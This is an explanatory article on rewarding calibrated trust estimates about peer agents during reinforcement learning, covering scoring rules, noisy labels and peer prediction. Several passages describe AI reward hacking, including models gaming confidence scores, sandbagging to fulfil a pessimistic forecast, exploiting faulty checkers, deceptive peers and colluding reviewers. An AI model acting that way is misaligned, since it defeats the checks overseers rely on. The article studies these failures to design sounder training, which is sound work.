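# Rewarding calibrated beliefs about other agents' reliability during reinforcement learning

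## What a trust estimate is and why agents are trained to form one

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps and can use tools or other agents. When agents work together, each receives answers, plans, code reviews or other material from the others, and some of it is wrong. An agent that can judge how likely another agent is to be right can use that judgement to decide what to use and what to check. Researchers can train this judgement during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The agent states a probability that another agent will succeed. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule computes a number from the stated probability and the outcome, and that number serves as a training signal.

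Suppose an agent answers mathematics questions with the help of two peers, A and B. A peer is another agent whose work or advice the agent in training can use. Before each question, the agent sees that A answered 8 of 10 earlier questions correctly and B answered 5 of 10. It then reads the new question and both peers' answers, and gives a final answer. If A and B disagree and the agent cannot solve the question itself, their past results are the best evidence it has.

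Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) built a similar setup in *Epistemic Context Learning*, with two peers, a five-round history, and questions in mathematics and programming. In their diagnostic experiments, one peer was always right and the other always wrong, so the agent only had to work out which was which. Peers like A and B are harder to judge, because A is better than B but still fails often enough that the agent needs to know how much better it is.

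### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. A language model is itself the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a response is a sample from those probabilities. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent did. In the example, the agent gets a task reward, meaning a reward for succeeding at the job itself, of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

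Policy gradient methods connect the two. The model generates some responses, and the training algorithm changes its parameters so that the better responses become more probable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the update as

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(response | prompt)

where the gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters θ to make that response more likely, and Ψ is a number for how good the response was. A positive Ψ makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Most current methods use the advantage for Ψ, meaning how much better the response did than the average.

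Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets that average with little computation. The agent answers the same question several times, and the advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the agent answers a question eight times and is right twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the reward. When the reward comes only at the end, every word of a response gets the same advantage, including words that did not affect the result.

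### Reliability, trust and reliance

Peer A's reliability, r, is the true probability that A succeeds at a given kind of task under stated conditions. Nobody can observe r directly. The trust estimate, q, is the probability that the agent assigns to A's success. Reliance is whether the agent uses, checks, or ignores A's work, or hands A the whole job.

A trust estimate should be specific to a kind of task, because the same agent can be more reliable at one kind than another. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) works through an experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems, so its reliability as a planner was about 0.40. Its reliability was quite different when it judged plans, where it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones and rejected 1 of 55 valid ones. When a separate program checked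 each plan and sent invalid ones back for revision, 88 of 100 came out valid. That figure measures GPT-4 and the checker together, so an agent that used 0.88 as its estimate for GPT-4 alone would trust it far too much.

Research on how people use machines makes similar distinctions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) separates trustworthiness, a property of the system, from trust, a state of the person using it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat reliance as separate, observable behaviour and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Trust and reliance can differ even in direction, as when students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, partly for social reasons. In an example from *Impact of Expertise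 and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), workers may consider an agent highly accurate but still do a high-stakes task themselves.

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, use observed reliance as a stand-in for trust because, they argue, there is no definitive way to measure what team members privately believe. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to improve a team's decisions. It would not work here, because reliance also depends on how serious an error would be and how much effort a check takes, and neither affects whether A is right.

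Suppose the agent's estimate for A is 0.9, a check carries a penalty of 1, and the check catches and repairs every error. The expected penalty for using A's answer unchecked is then 0.1 times the penalty for an error. If an error carries a penalty of 5, the expected penalty is 0.5, so the agent should not check. If an error carries a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 10, so the agent should check, even though its estimate is the same and still correct.

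Real checks are worse than this. In the block-planning experiment, 100 checks by GPT-4 would have stopped only 7 of the 45 invalid plans and would have discarded one good plan. If each check carries a penalty of 1, and ignoring the lost plan, checking is worthwhile only when the penalty for executing a bad plan exceeds about 14, compared with about 2.2 for a perfect checker. So even when a peer is unreliable, a check is justified only if the checker catches enough of the bad plans.

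A good trust estimate does not guarantee good decisions. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave language models the exact probabilities about their partners. This corrected some mistakes, but the models made new ones that largely offset the improvement.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination make a set of trust estimates useful. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the answers given a 70% chance of being right turn out right. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate successes from failures. A set of estimates can have either property without the other.

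Suppose A answers ten new questions, five in algebra and then five in geometry, and gets six right. Three agents, X, Y and Z, each state beforehand how likely A is to be right.

| Question | A's answer | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (algebra) | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 (algebra) | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 (algebra) | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 (algebra) | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
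| 5 (algebra) | wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 (geometry) | right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 7 (geometry) | right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 8 (geometry) | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 9 (geometry) | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 (geometry) | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

X is perfectly calibrated, since six of ten is 60%, but its estimates don't help decide which of A's answers to check. Y is also calibrated, since four of the five answers it put at 0.8 were right, as were two of the five it put at 0.4. Y can also discriminate somewhat between right and wrong answers. If we pick one of each at random and count a tie as half, Y gives the right one the higher estimate 71% of the time, compared with 50% for X. Z separates right answers from wrong ones every time but is badly calibrated, because every answer it put at 0.7 was wrong.

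Z's fault is easier to fix than X's. Anyone with enough past results could relabel Z's 0.9 as "nearly certain" and its 0.7 as "nearly hopeless", but relabelling X's single number would not separate anything. X's fault is also an easy mistake to make, because it comes from keeping one overall score for a peer whose skills are uneven. *CADMAS-CTX* (2026), a method for deciding which agent should get a task, keeps separate estimates for different kinds of task because a single global score can make two agents with different strengths both look mediocre.

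Ten questions can illustrate calibration but are far too few to test it, because a peer whose true reliability in algebra was 0.6 would still get exactly four of five algebra questions right about a quarter of the time.

### From past results to an estimate

With a clean record, the agent's estimate for A takes one line of arithmetic. Start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before any evidence. The probability of a particular sequence with 8 successes and 2 failures is r⁸(1 − r)², so after the ten trials the plausibility of each value of r is proportional to that expression. This curve is a Beta distribution, written Beta(9, 3), where each parameter is one more than the matching count. The probability that A succeeds next time is its mean:

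q = (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 9/12 = 0.75

The estimate is below the raw success rate of 0.80 because, with only ten trials, the prior still pulls it towards one half. For B the same sum gives 6/12, or 0.50. One more success would move A to 10/13, about 0.77, and one more failure to 9/13, about 0.69. The standard deviation of A's curve is 0.12, so values of r from the low 0.60s to the high 0.80s are plausible. If A had been right on 80 of 100 trials, the estimate would be 0.79 and the standard deviation 0.04.

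Several systems of language-model agents use this formula. *MDForge* (2026), which designs molecular simulations, uses it to weight each expert agent's vote. The result is the posterior mean, which is 0.75 for A, although the paper calls it a maximum-likelihood estimate, which would be 0.80. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiation, the language model counts each counterpart's good and bad acts in the transcript, and ordinary code computes the mean.

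Training an agent to estimate trust might help when the formula's assumptions fail. The formula assumes that someone has already sorted the past into comparable trials and marked each one a success or a failure, and that r has stayed the same. A real record may mix algebra with geometry, or span an update that changed the peer. It may also be a long transcript with no marks, which is why the negotiation system still needs a language model to do the counting. Deciding which past cases resemble the present one takes judgement, which a trained model might learn. When the counts are reliable and the tasks are similar, though, 9/12 is hard to improve on, and a trained estimate should at least match it.

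### What the task reward leaves open

Training on the task reward partly teaches an agent which peers to trust, because an agent that trusts the wrong peer gives wrong answers and loses reward. But the agent is rewarded for its final answer, so its belief about a peer affects the reward only by changing that answer.

Suppose B has dropped out and the agent, working alone, would be right half the time. It should then adopt A's answer whenever q is above 0.5, so an estimate of 0.55 leads to the same answer and the same reward as 0.75 or 0.99. Suppose also that, in GRPO, two of the eight sampled responses adopt A's answer, one after reasoning that A is 75% reliable and the other after reasoning that A is 99% reliable. If A is right, both responses get the same positive advantage. The update reinforces both estimates if A is right and discourages both if A is wrong, regardless of which estimate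 is more accurate.

A more elaborate task reward can have the same gap. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) has agents revise their answers after seeing a selected peer's. Each agent's reward is the average of its improvement and its final score. On questions marked right or wrong, an agent earns 1 for moving from wrong to right, 0.5 for staying right, 0 for staying wrong and −0.5 for moving from right to wrong. This rewards useful consultation, but an agent could do well without estimating the probability that its peer is right.

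The gap would narrow if the stakes varied. When checking A's answer sometimes takes little effort and sometimes a lot, the level of trust at which a check is worthwhile also varies. To choose well in every case, the agent must act as if it had a roughly accurate estimate of A's reliability. Even then, training would shape only the agent's choices, and any probability it stated could still be wrong.

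There is some direct evidence that the gap matters with peers. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained with GRPO on final answers alone learned little about their peers from the history. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), experience of peers changed whom agents consulted, with no detected gain in answer accuracy. In such a case, a reward for accuracy gives little signal about whom to consult.

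The obvious remedy is to score the estimate itself. The agent may then learn to state probabilities that match how often its peers succeed, or it may game the score by raising it through some means other than forming and stating a more accurate belief.

Both possibilities have support, nearly all of it from models that state confidence in their own answers. Damani and colleagues' method RLCR, summarised in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), rewards a model for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence. Its designers proved that this combination favours both correctness and calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends the analysis to a wider family of such rewards and shows gaming of the confidence score on practical datasets.

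It is uncertain how far either result carries over to forecasts about peers, because an agent has less control over a peer's answer than over its own. A model that forecasts its own success can make a pessimistic forecast come true by answering badly on purpose. The agent in the example cannot make a pessimistic forecast about A come true this way, provided that A answers first and never learns what the agent predicted.

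## Defining the outcome to predict and obtaining its label

The designer of the training has to choose an event for the agent to predict and find a label for it, a 1 or a 0 that records whether the event happened. One such event is "peer A's answer to this question passes the tests". After the tests run, a scoring rule can compare the result with the probability that the agent stated beforehand. No scoring rule can grade an answer to "is peer A trustworthy?", because nothing that happens later settles that question.

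### Choosing the event

If the designer asks for the probability that A "succeeds" without defining success, training will fit the estimate to whatever definition the labels follow. The agent may become perfectly calibrated under that definition while its users have a different one in mind.

The event's definition must specify the tasks it covers, because if A is much better at algebra than at geometry, one overall figure for A is wrong for both. An agent needs an estimate for the whole class of tasks when it must pick a partner before seeing the work, and an estimate for a particular answer when it is deciding whether to check that answer.

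The definition of the event must also specify how much help A gets and how many attempts it has. For instance, GPT-4's plans for stacking blocks were valid more than twice as often with a checking program as without one. If A has a 0.5 chance of passing on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has a 0.875 chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

Peers can also change during training. If a developer replaces A with a weaker version halfway through, A's reliability might fall from 0.9 to 0.7. An agent that cannot see the version number will learn to state 0.8, which matches the average of all the labels but is wrong for both versions. The designer can avoid this by including the version in the event's definition and showing it to the agent.

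A peer may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one or because it is trying to mislead. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, note that many models of trust rely on characteristics such as ability and integrity. A label for whether peer A's answer is right doesn't separate these two. Suppose A has a reason to mislead on 10% of questions, and is right on 18% of those and 98% of the rest. Its overall reliability is 0.90, so an agent that always states 0.90 is calibrated, but that estimate is far too high on the questions where A has a reason to mislead. A designer who cares about honesty needs a label for whether A reported what it believed. In an experiment, the designer can create that label by instructing some peers to deceive, or read it from the hidden state of a simulated environment. The label is rarely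 available for a deployed peer.

The definition also needs a rule for refusals and timeouts. Counting refusals as failures makes a cautious peer look unreliable, while dropping them limits the estimate to questions that A chose to answer. When the agent never used A, there may be no outcome to record.

A precisely defined event can still be the wrong one to predict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checking, describes a logic benchmark where the task was to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels that the rule was meant to predict. One model learned to list labels without finding a rule, and did so on up to 74% of hard tasks. An agent could predict perfectly how often that model passes and still know little about how often it finds the rule. In another experiment from the survey, researchers trained models with a checker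 that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. If an agent's predictions about such a model were scored with the same faulty checker, the agent would learn to trust the model.

### Labels from checkers, delayed results and judges

The best labels usually come from an answer key or a set of tests, but these can be wrong too. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers of mathematics answers seldom accept a wrong answer, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of right ones. On general science questions the figure falls to between 35% and 58%. A typical cause is a difference in format, such as when a checker that compares text rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Tests of computer programs tend instead to accept wrong programs. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software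 repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

Other labels arrive late, such as whether a code change causes a fault over the following month. These labels can be very accurate if the designer waits long enough. If 60% of bad changes cause a visible fault within 30 days, assigning labels at 30 days marks the other 40% as successes. Waiting longer reduces this error, but by then a developer may have updated the peer. The agent will have changed too, so the designer has to store each estimate with the evidence behind it.

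When there is no answer key, test or later result to check against, another language model can act as the judge, which is convenient but often much less accurate. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one model judge in the survey accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. Nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

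### How label errors move the estimate

Let y be 1 if A is right and 0 if A is wrong, and let z be the label. The false-negative rate, e1, is the probability that z is 0 when A is right. The false-positive rate, e0, is the probability that z is 1 when A is wrong. Assume for now that these rates are the same for every question and every answer. A label of 1 then appears either because A is right and the checker accepts the answer, or because A is wrong and the checker accepts it anyway:

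P(z = 1) = r(1 − e1) + (1 − r)e0

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the agent gets its best expected score only by honestly stating the probability of the event being scored. That event is now z = 1, which is different from A being right. For example, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If P is the probability that z = 1, the expected penalty for stating q is P(1 − q)² + (1 − P)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − P), so the penalty is smallest at q = P.

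With r = 0.9, e1 = 0.1 and e0 = 0.2, P is 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.83. The agent should state 0.9, but training pushes it towards 0.83. More data will not fix this, because 0.83 is the correct forecast of the label.

The same formula can be written as P = e0 + (1 − e1 − e0)r. Label errors multiply the difference in reliability between peers by the factor in brackets, which statisticians call Youden's J. Here J is 0.7, so a peer with reliability 0.9 appears less reliable, at 0.83, and a peer with reliability 0.3 appears more reliable, at 0.41. With the error rates of the MATH-500 judge, J is about 0.50 and the same peers appear to have reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.49.

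Labels can rank peers in the wrong order when the checker's error rates differ between peers, though not when the rates are equal. Suppose peer A is right 90% of the time, but the checker rejects a fifth of its right answers because of their format, while peer B is right 80% of the time and the checker never errs on its work. By these labels, A is right 72% of the time and B 80%, so an agent that predicts the labels perfectly will trust B more, even though A is more reliable.

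### Correcting the score

If the designer knows the error rates, there is a way to remove the bias. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, replace the ordinary score with one that has the same expected value as a score based on the truth. Let S(q, 1) be the ordinary score for stating q when A is right, and S(q, 0) the score when A is wrong. The surrogate score φ depends on the label:

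φ(q, label 1) = [(1 − e0)S(q, 1) − e1·S(q, 0)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

φ(q, label 0) = [(1 − e1)S(q, 0) − e0·S(q, 1)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

To see why this works, suppose A is right. The label is then 1 with probability 1 − e1 and 0 with probability e1. Weighting the two lines by those probabilities and adding them cancels the S(q, 0) terms and leaves S(q, 1). If A is wrong, the same steps leave S(q, 0).

This example uses the negative Brier score as S, so higher is better, and the same numbers as before. For an estimate of 0.9, S(q, 1) is −0.01 and S(q, 0) is −0.81. The surrogate score is then 0.104 when the label is 1 and −1.039 when it is 0. Since the label is 1 with probability 0.83, the average is −0.090. The table compares these scores with those for an estimate of 0.83.

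| Stated estimate | Average score, true labels | Average score, noisy labels | Average surrogate score, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | −0.0949 | −0.1411 | −0.0949 |
| 0.90 | −0.0900 | −0.1460 | −0.0900 |

Uncorrected noisy labels favour 0.83. The surrogate score favours 0.90, and its averages match those for true labels.

The correction makes each score noisier. At q = 0.9, the standard deviation rises from 0.24 with true labels to 0.43 with the surrogate, so it takes about three times as many labels to estimate the average score as precisely. As e1 + e0 approaches 1, the noise grows without limit. At exactly 1, the label is equally likely to be 1 whether A is right or wrong, so no correction is possible.

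A simpler option is to train on the noisy labels and convert the estimate afterwards. Solving the formula for r gives r = (P − e0)/(1 − e1 − e0), which here is (0.83 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.9. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this method to correct model judges' scores for their error rates when evaluating a model, and estimates those rates from a human-labelled sample.

Both methods need accurate error rates. For trust estimates, the most serious mistake is to measure the rates on one peer and apply them to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions. Its J was about 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In a case study that included these questions, using one shared correction for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the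 better model was worse. Each peer therefore needs its own measured error rates. At a J of 0.09, an error of 0.02 in the measured acceptance rate moves the corrected estimate by about 0.2, so when J is this low it is probably better to find another source of labels.

A judge's error rates can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a model judge, working without an answer key, whose false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model it judged became stronger. Suppose a peer is right half the time and the judge never rejects a right answer. With a false-positive rate of 0.83, the judge accepts 91.5% of the peer's answers. A designer who still corrects for a rate of 0.32 would estimate the peer's reliability as 0.875 instead of 0.5.

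The training data will not usually reveal such a mistake. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the data observed during training are in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, and they instead use audits that provide additional feedback about correctness. Human auditors also make errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates measured against a person's labels show how often the judge disagrees with that person. Correcting for this requires knowing the person's own error rates and assuming that the person and the judge err independently given the truth.

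### Peer prediction when there is no ground truth

Sometimes nobody can find out whether A was right, even for a sample. Peer prediction methods score one agent's report against another agent's report about the same thing. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction with Private Beliefs*, explain the basic method with two buyers who rate a product. The numbers in their example work equally well for two reviewers of A's answer.

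Suppose 70% of A's answers are good. A reviewer privately likes a good answer with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.1. The reviewers form their opinions independently, and everyone, including the designer, knows these three numbers.

1. Reviewer 1 reads the answer and reports "approve" or "reject".
2. The designer turns this report into a forecast of what reviewer 2 will report. Before reading the answer, reviewer 1 should expect reviewer 2 to approve with probability 0.59. Liking the answer makes it more likely to be good and raises this to 0.76, and disliking it lowers it to 0.34.
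3. Reviewer 2 reports its own opinion.
4. A strictly proper scoring rule scores the forecast against reviewer 2's report, and reviewer 1 receives the score.

With a reward of 1 minus the Brier score, if reviewer 1 judges the answer good, its expected reward is 0.82 for approving and 0.64 for rejecting. If it judges the answer bad, its expected reward is 0.78 for rejecting and 0.60 for approving. So if reviewer 2 is honest, reviewer 1 gets the highest expected reward by being honest too.

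This method depends on the reviewers' opinions being correlated. If reviewer 1's opinion of an answer did not help predict reviewer 2's, either report from reviewer 1 would produce the same forecast, and the score could not reward honesty. The method also requires the designer to know the probabilities. Witkowski and Parkes relax that requirement by asking each reviewer for a forecast before and after seeing the product. If the forecast rises, the designer infers that the reviewer had a good experience.

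A bigger problem is that the reviewers can get a higher reward by ignoring the answer. If both always approve, their reports contain no information about A, but each forecast is 0.76 and the reward is always 0.94. Honest reviewers average 0.80. Always approving is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither reviewer gains by changing its behaviour alone, since rejecting would earn only 0.56.

Methods that use many tasks at once can remove this advantage. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) introduced the Correlated Agreement mechanism, which rewards honest reporting strictly more than any strategy that ignores the evidence. More generally, *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) builds on a theorem that a mechanism is truthful if it rewards each agent according to a suitable measure of mutual information, which is how much one agent's reports reveal about another's.

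One such measure is the determinant of a two-by-two table that counts each combination of two reviewers' verdicts. Suppose the reviewers judge ten answers. They both approve four, both reject four, and disagree once in each direction. The determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. If they both approve all ten, it is 10 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0, so approving everything earns nothing. However, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes that under several mechanisms of this kind an honest agent sometimes gets a negative score, so an agent that dislikes risk may still prefer a constant report.

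Even an honest equilibrium rewards forecasts of another agent's report, which may differ from the truth. Liu and Chen relate reports to the truth by estimating reviewers' error rates from how often one reviewer approves an answer, how often two approve the same answer, and how often three do. If reviewers err independently given the truth, these three frequencies determine the share of good answers and the average rates of approving bad answers and rejecting good ones, provided the designer knows whether more than half the answers are good. Without knowing that, the designer can't distinguish honest reviewers from reviewers who reverse every opinion. The designer can then use a random reviewer's report as a noisy label and apply the surrogate score. If all reviewers always approve, the two estimated error rates add up to 1, so the designer can detect the problem, and the method gives no reward.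 On seven sets of human judgements, the resulting scores ranked reports much as scores based on the truth did. *Replication Markets* (2020) applied the same idea to forecasts whose outcomes were unavailable.

### Experiments with language models

Recent experiments have used these ideas to train or evaluate language models. They reward answers or verdicts on answers, and none trains an agent to state how likely a particular peer is to be right. But they show what happens to the different kinds of reward under optimisation.

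Rewarding plain agreement can produce the uninformative equilibrium. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model received a reward for matching the majority of its own sampled answers to science questions. In two examples from late in training, its reasoning reached the correct answer, but its final answer was 0. Every sample gave 0, so each received full reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found a similar collapse, in which the reward rose suddenly as accuracy on held-out questions fell.

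In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used GRPO with a reward called the Bayesian Truth Serum. After reading a user's opinion, a model answered each true-or-false question 64 times, each time also predicting how common each answer would be. The reward had two parts, one for giving an answer that was more common than the group predicted and one for predicting the group's answers accurately. If all 64 responses gave the same answer and predicted it with certainty, they earned zero and produced no gradient.

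On the main model, the share of answers that changed under the user's influence fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that influence rose from 80% to 93%. Without the prediction part, the model collapsed onto a single answer. This is useful evidence that scored predictions about other responses can stabilise training, although all the responses came from one model and the predictions were about which answer was common, not which was correct. Three of the five models tested showed only small changes in either direction on the same questions.

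Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored each model's answer by how much it helped a separate, often much smaller, "expert" model predict another model's answer. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, which recovered most of the lost accuracy with an expert of only 135 million parameters.

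The score was a much weaker source of labels for individual answers. Its correlation with correctness was at best 0.19, with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, and was negative with a 7-billion-parameter one. Averaging over subject areas gave better results, with a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics, but the correlation was close to zero in the humanities and negative for general knowledge. In one setup, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. The score was more resistant to deception with a smaller expert, but the theory does not cover groups that collude.

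*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting closer to judging peers. Several models, each built on a different base model, judge whether another model's answer is right, and each earns a reward based on the determinants of its agreement tables with the others. The method improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over earlier methods on several benchmarks. It adjusts how the models report without changing their weights, so it doesn't show whether models trained on the same reward with reinforcement learning would stay honest.

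### Learning an adviser's reliability without feedback

People often have to judge advisers without learning who was right, and Pescetelli and Yeung tested how well they do it. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers decided which of two boxes contained more dots, heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, and could then revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

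Volunteers without feedback still changed their answers more in response to the more accurate advisers. They also gave these advisers higher trust ratings, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment found no reliable difference between the two groups, although with 23 people in each it could have missed a moderate one.

The volunteers could learn something about an adviser's accuracy from how often the adviser agreed with them. If a person is right with probability a, an adviser with probability b, and their errors are independent, then on a question with two possible answers they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The volunteers were right about 70% of the time, so an adviser with 80% accuracy would agree with them 62% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy would agree 54% of the time. The person's own answer serves as a noisy label with e1 =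 e0 = 0.3, so the earlier correction recovers the first adviser's accuracy as (0.62 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.8.

In the second experiment, also with 46 people, the advisers' errors were no longer independent of the volunteer's. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with the volunteer 80% of the time, because it usually repeated the volunteer's mistakes, while another was right 80% of the time and agreed 60% of the time. Without feedback, trust ratings followed agreement and showed no detectable effect of accuracy. Accuracy had some effect on how far people changed their answers, but less than agreement did. Even volunteers who received feedback gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often.

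The correction also fails here. For the inaccurate adviser it gives (0.8 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.25, which cannot be a probability, so the failure is at least detectable. With a weaker correlation between errors, the result would be plausible but still too high.

Confidence can help a learner tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones that agree with it equally often. People tend to be more confident when they are right, so agreement on a confident answer is better evidence of an adviser's accuracy than agreement on a guess. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated a learner that weighted agreement by confidence, and it could distinguish the two kinds of adviser, though agreement still affected its estimates much more than accuracy did. An AI agent with calibrated confidence in its own answers could use the same method. It would still overrate a peer that shares its confident mistakes, which is a particular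 risk when both run on the same underlying model.

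## Choosing a scoring rule

Even when the event is well defined and the labels are accurate, a badly chosen scoring rule trains the agent to state probabilities that don't match its evidence. Weather forecasters met this problem first. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier's 1950 paper as the first attempt to devise a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The examples below assume the labels are correct.

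### Proper and strictly proper rules

Let S(q, y) be the reward for stating q when the outcome is y, where y is 1 if peer A succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent believes that A will succeed with probability p, its expected reward for stating q is

p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0)

The rule is proper if, for every p, stating q = p maximizes the expected reward. It is strictly proper if q = p is always the only statement that does. A rule whose reward is always 1 is proper, but it gives the agent no reason to state one probability rather than another, so training needs a strictly proper rule.

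These definitions refer to beliefs, and it is debatable whether a language model has any. Waghmare and Ziegel give an equivalent condition that does not mention them. Under a strictly proper rule, the estimates with the best average score are the true probabilities of success given the information the forecaster has.

As the previous section showed, the expected Brier loss is smallest when the agent states the true probability. Rearranging that loss shows how much any other statement adds. If A's reliability is r, the expected loss for stating q is

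r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = q² − 2rq + r

= (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

Stating q instead of r adds (q − r)², which is zero only at q = r, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The log score is ln q if A succeeds and ln(1 − q) if A fails. The log loss is the negative of this score, and its expected value has slope (q − r)/(q(1 − q)), which is also zero only at q = r. The spherical score is q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if A succeeds and (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if A fails. Its expected value is the length of the vector (r, 1 − r) times the cosine of its angle to (q, 1 − q). This is largest when the vectors point the same way, which again requires q = r.

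Absolute error, the distance between q and the outcome, isn't proper, though it looks just as reasonable. The table gives the expected loss under each rule when r = 0.7, with the spherical score subtracted from 1 so that lower is better in every column.

| Stated estimate | Brier | Log | Spherical | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.293 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.238 | 0.42 |
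| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.271 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, an honest agent expects to lose 0.42 and an agent that claims certainty expects to lose only 0.30, so training on this rule would teach the agent to overstate its confidence. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, shows that, in general, the best statement is 1 when the probability is above one half and 0 when it is below.

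A reward of 1 for naming the best peer and 0 otherwise can train an agent to rank its peers but not to state a probability for any of them. An agent that believes peers A and B have reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.50 will name A and get the same reward as one that believes they are 0.99 and 0.10, or 0.30 and 0.29.

The zero-one score gives a reward of 1 if the outcome the agent rated more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. If the other agent's reliability is 0.7, every estimate above 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.7. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

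### Why proper rules come from convex curves

All proper rules share one structure. John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, described it in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a version that covers any kind of outcome. For an outcome that is either 1 or 0, and leaving aside some technical conditions, a rule is proper exactly when there is a convex function G such that

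S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)·G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − q·G′(q)

Here G′ is the slope of G, and G(p) is the expected reward of an honest agent whose belief is p. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning its graph curves upwards with no straight stretches.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the formula with a picture of the curve G over the interval from 0 to 1 and its tangent line at the stated estimate q. The line's height at 1 is the reward if A succeeds, and its height at 0 is the reward if A fails. The expected reward of an agent with belief p is the line's height at p. Since G is convex, its tangent lines never rise above it, so the agent maximizes its expected reward by stating p, which makes the line touch the curve there.

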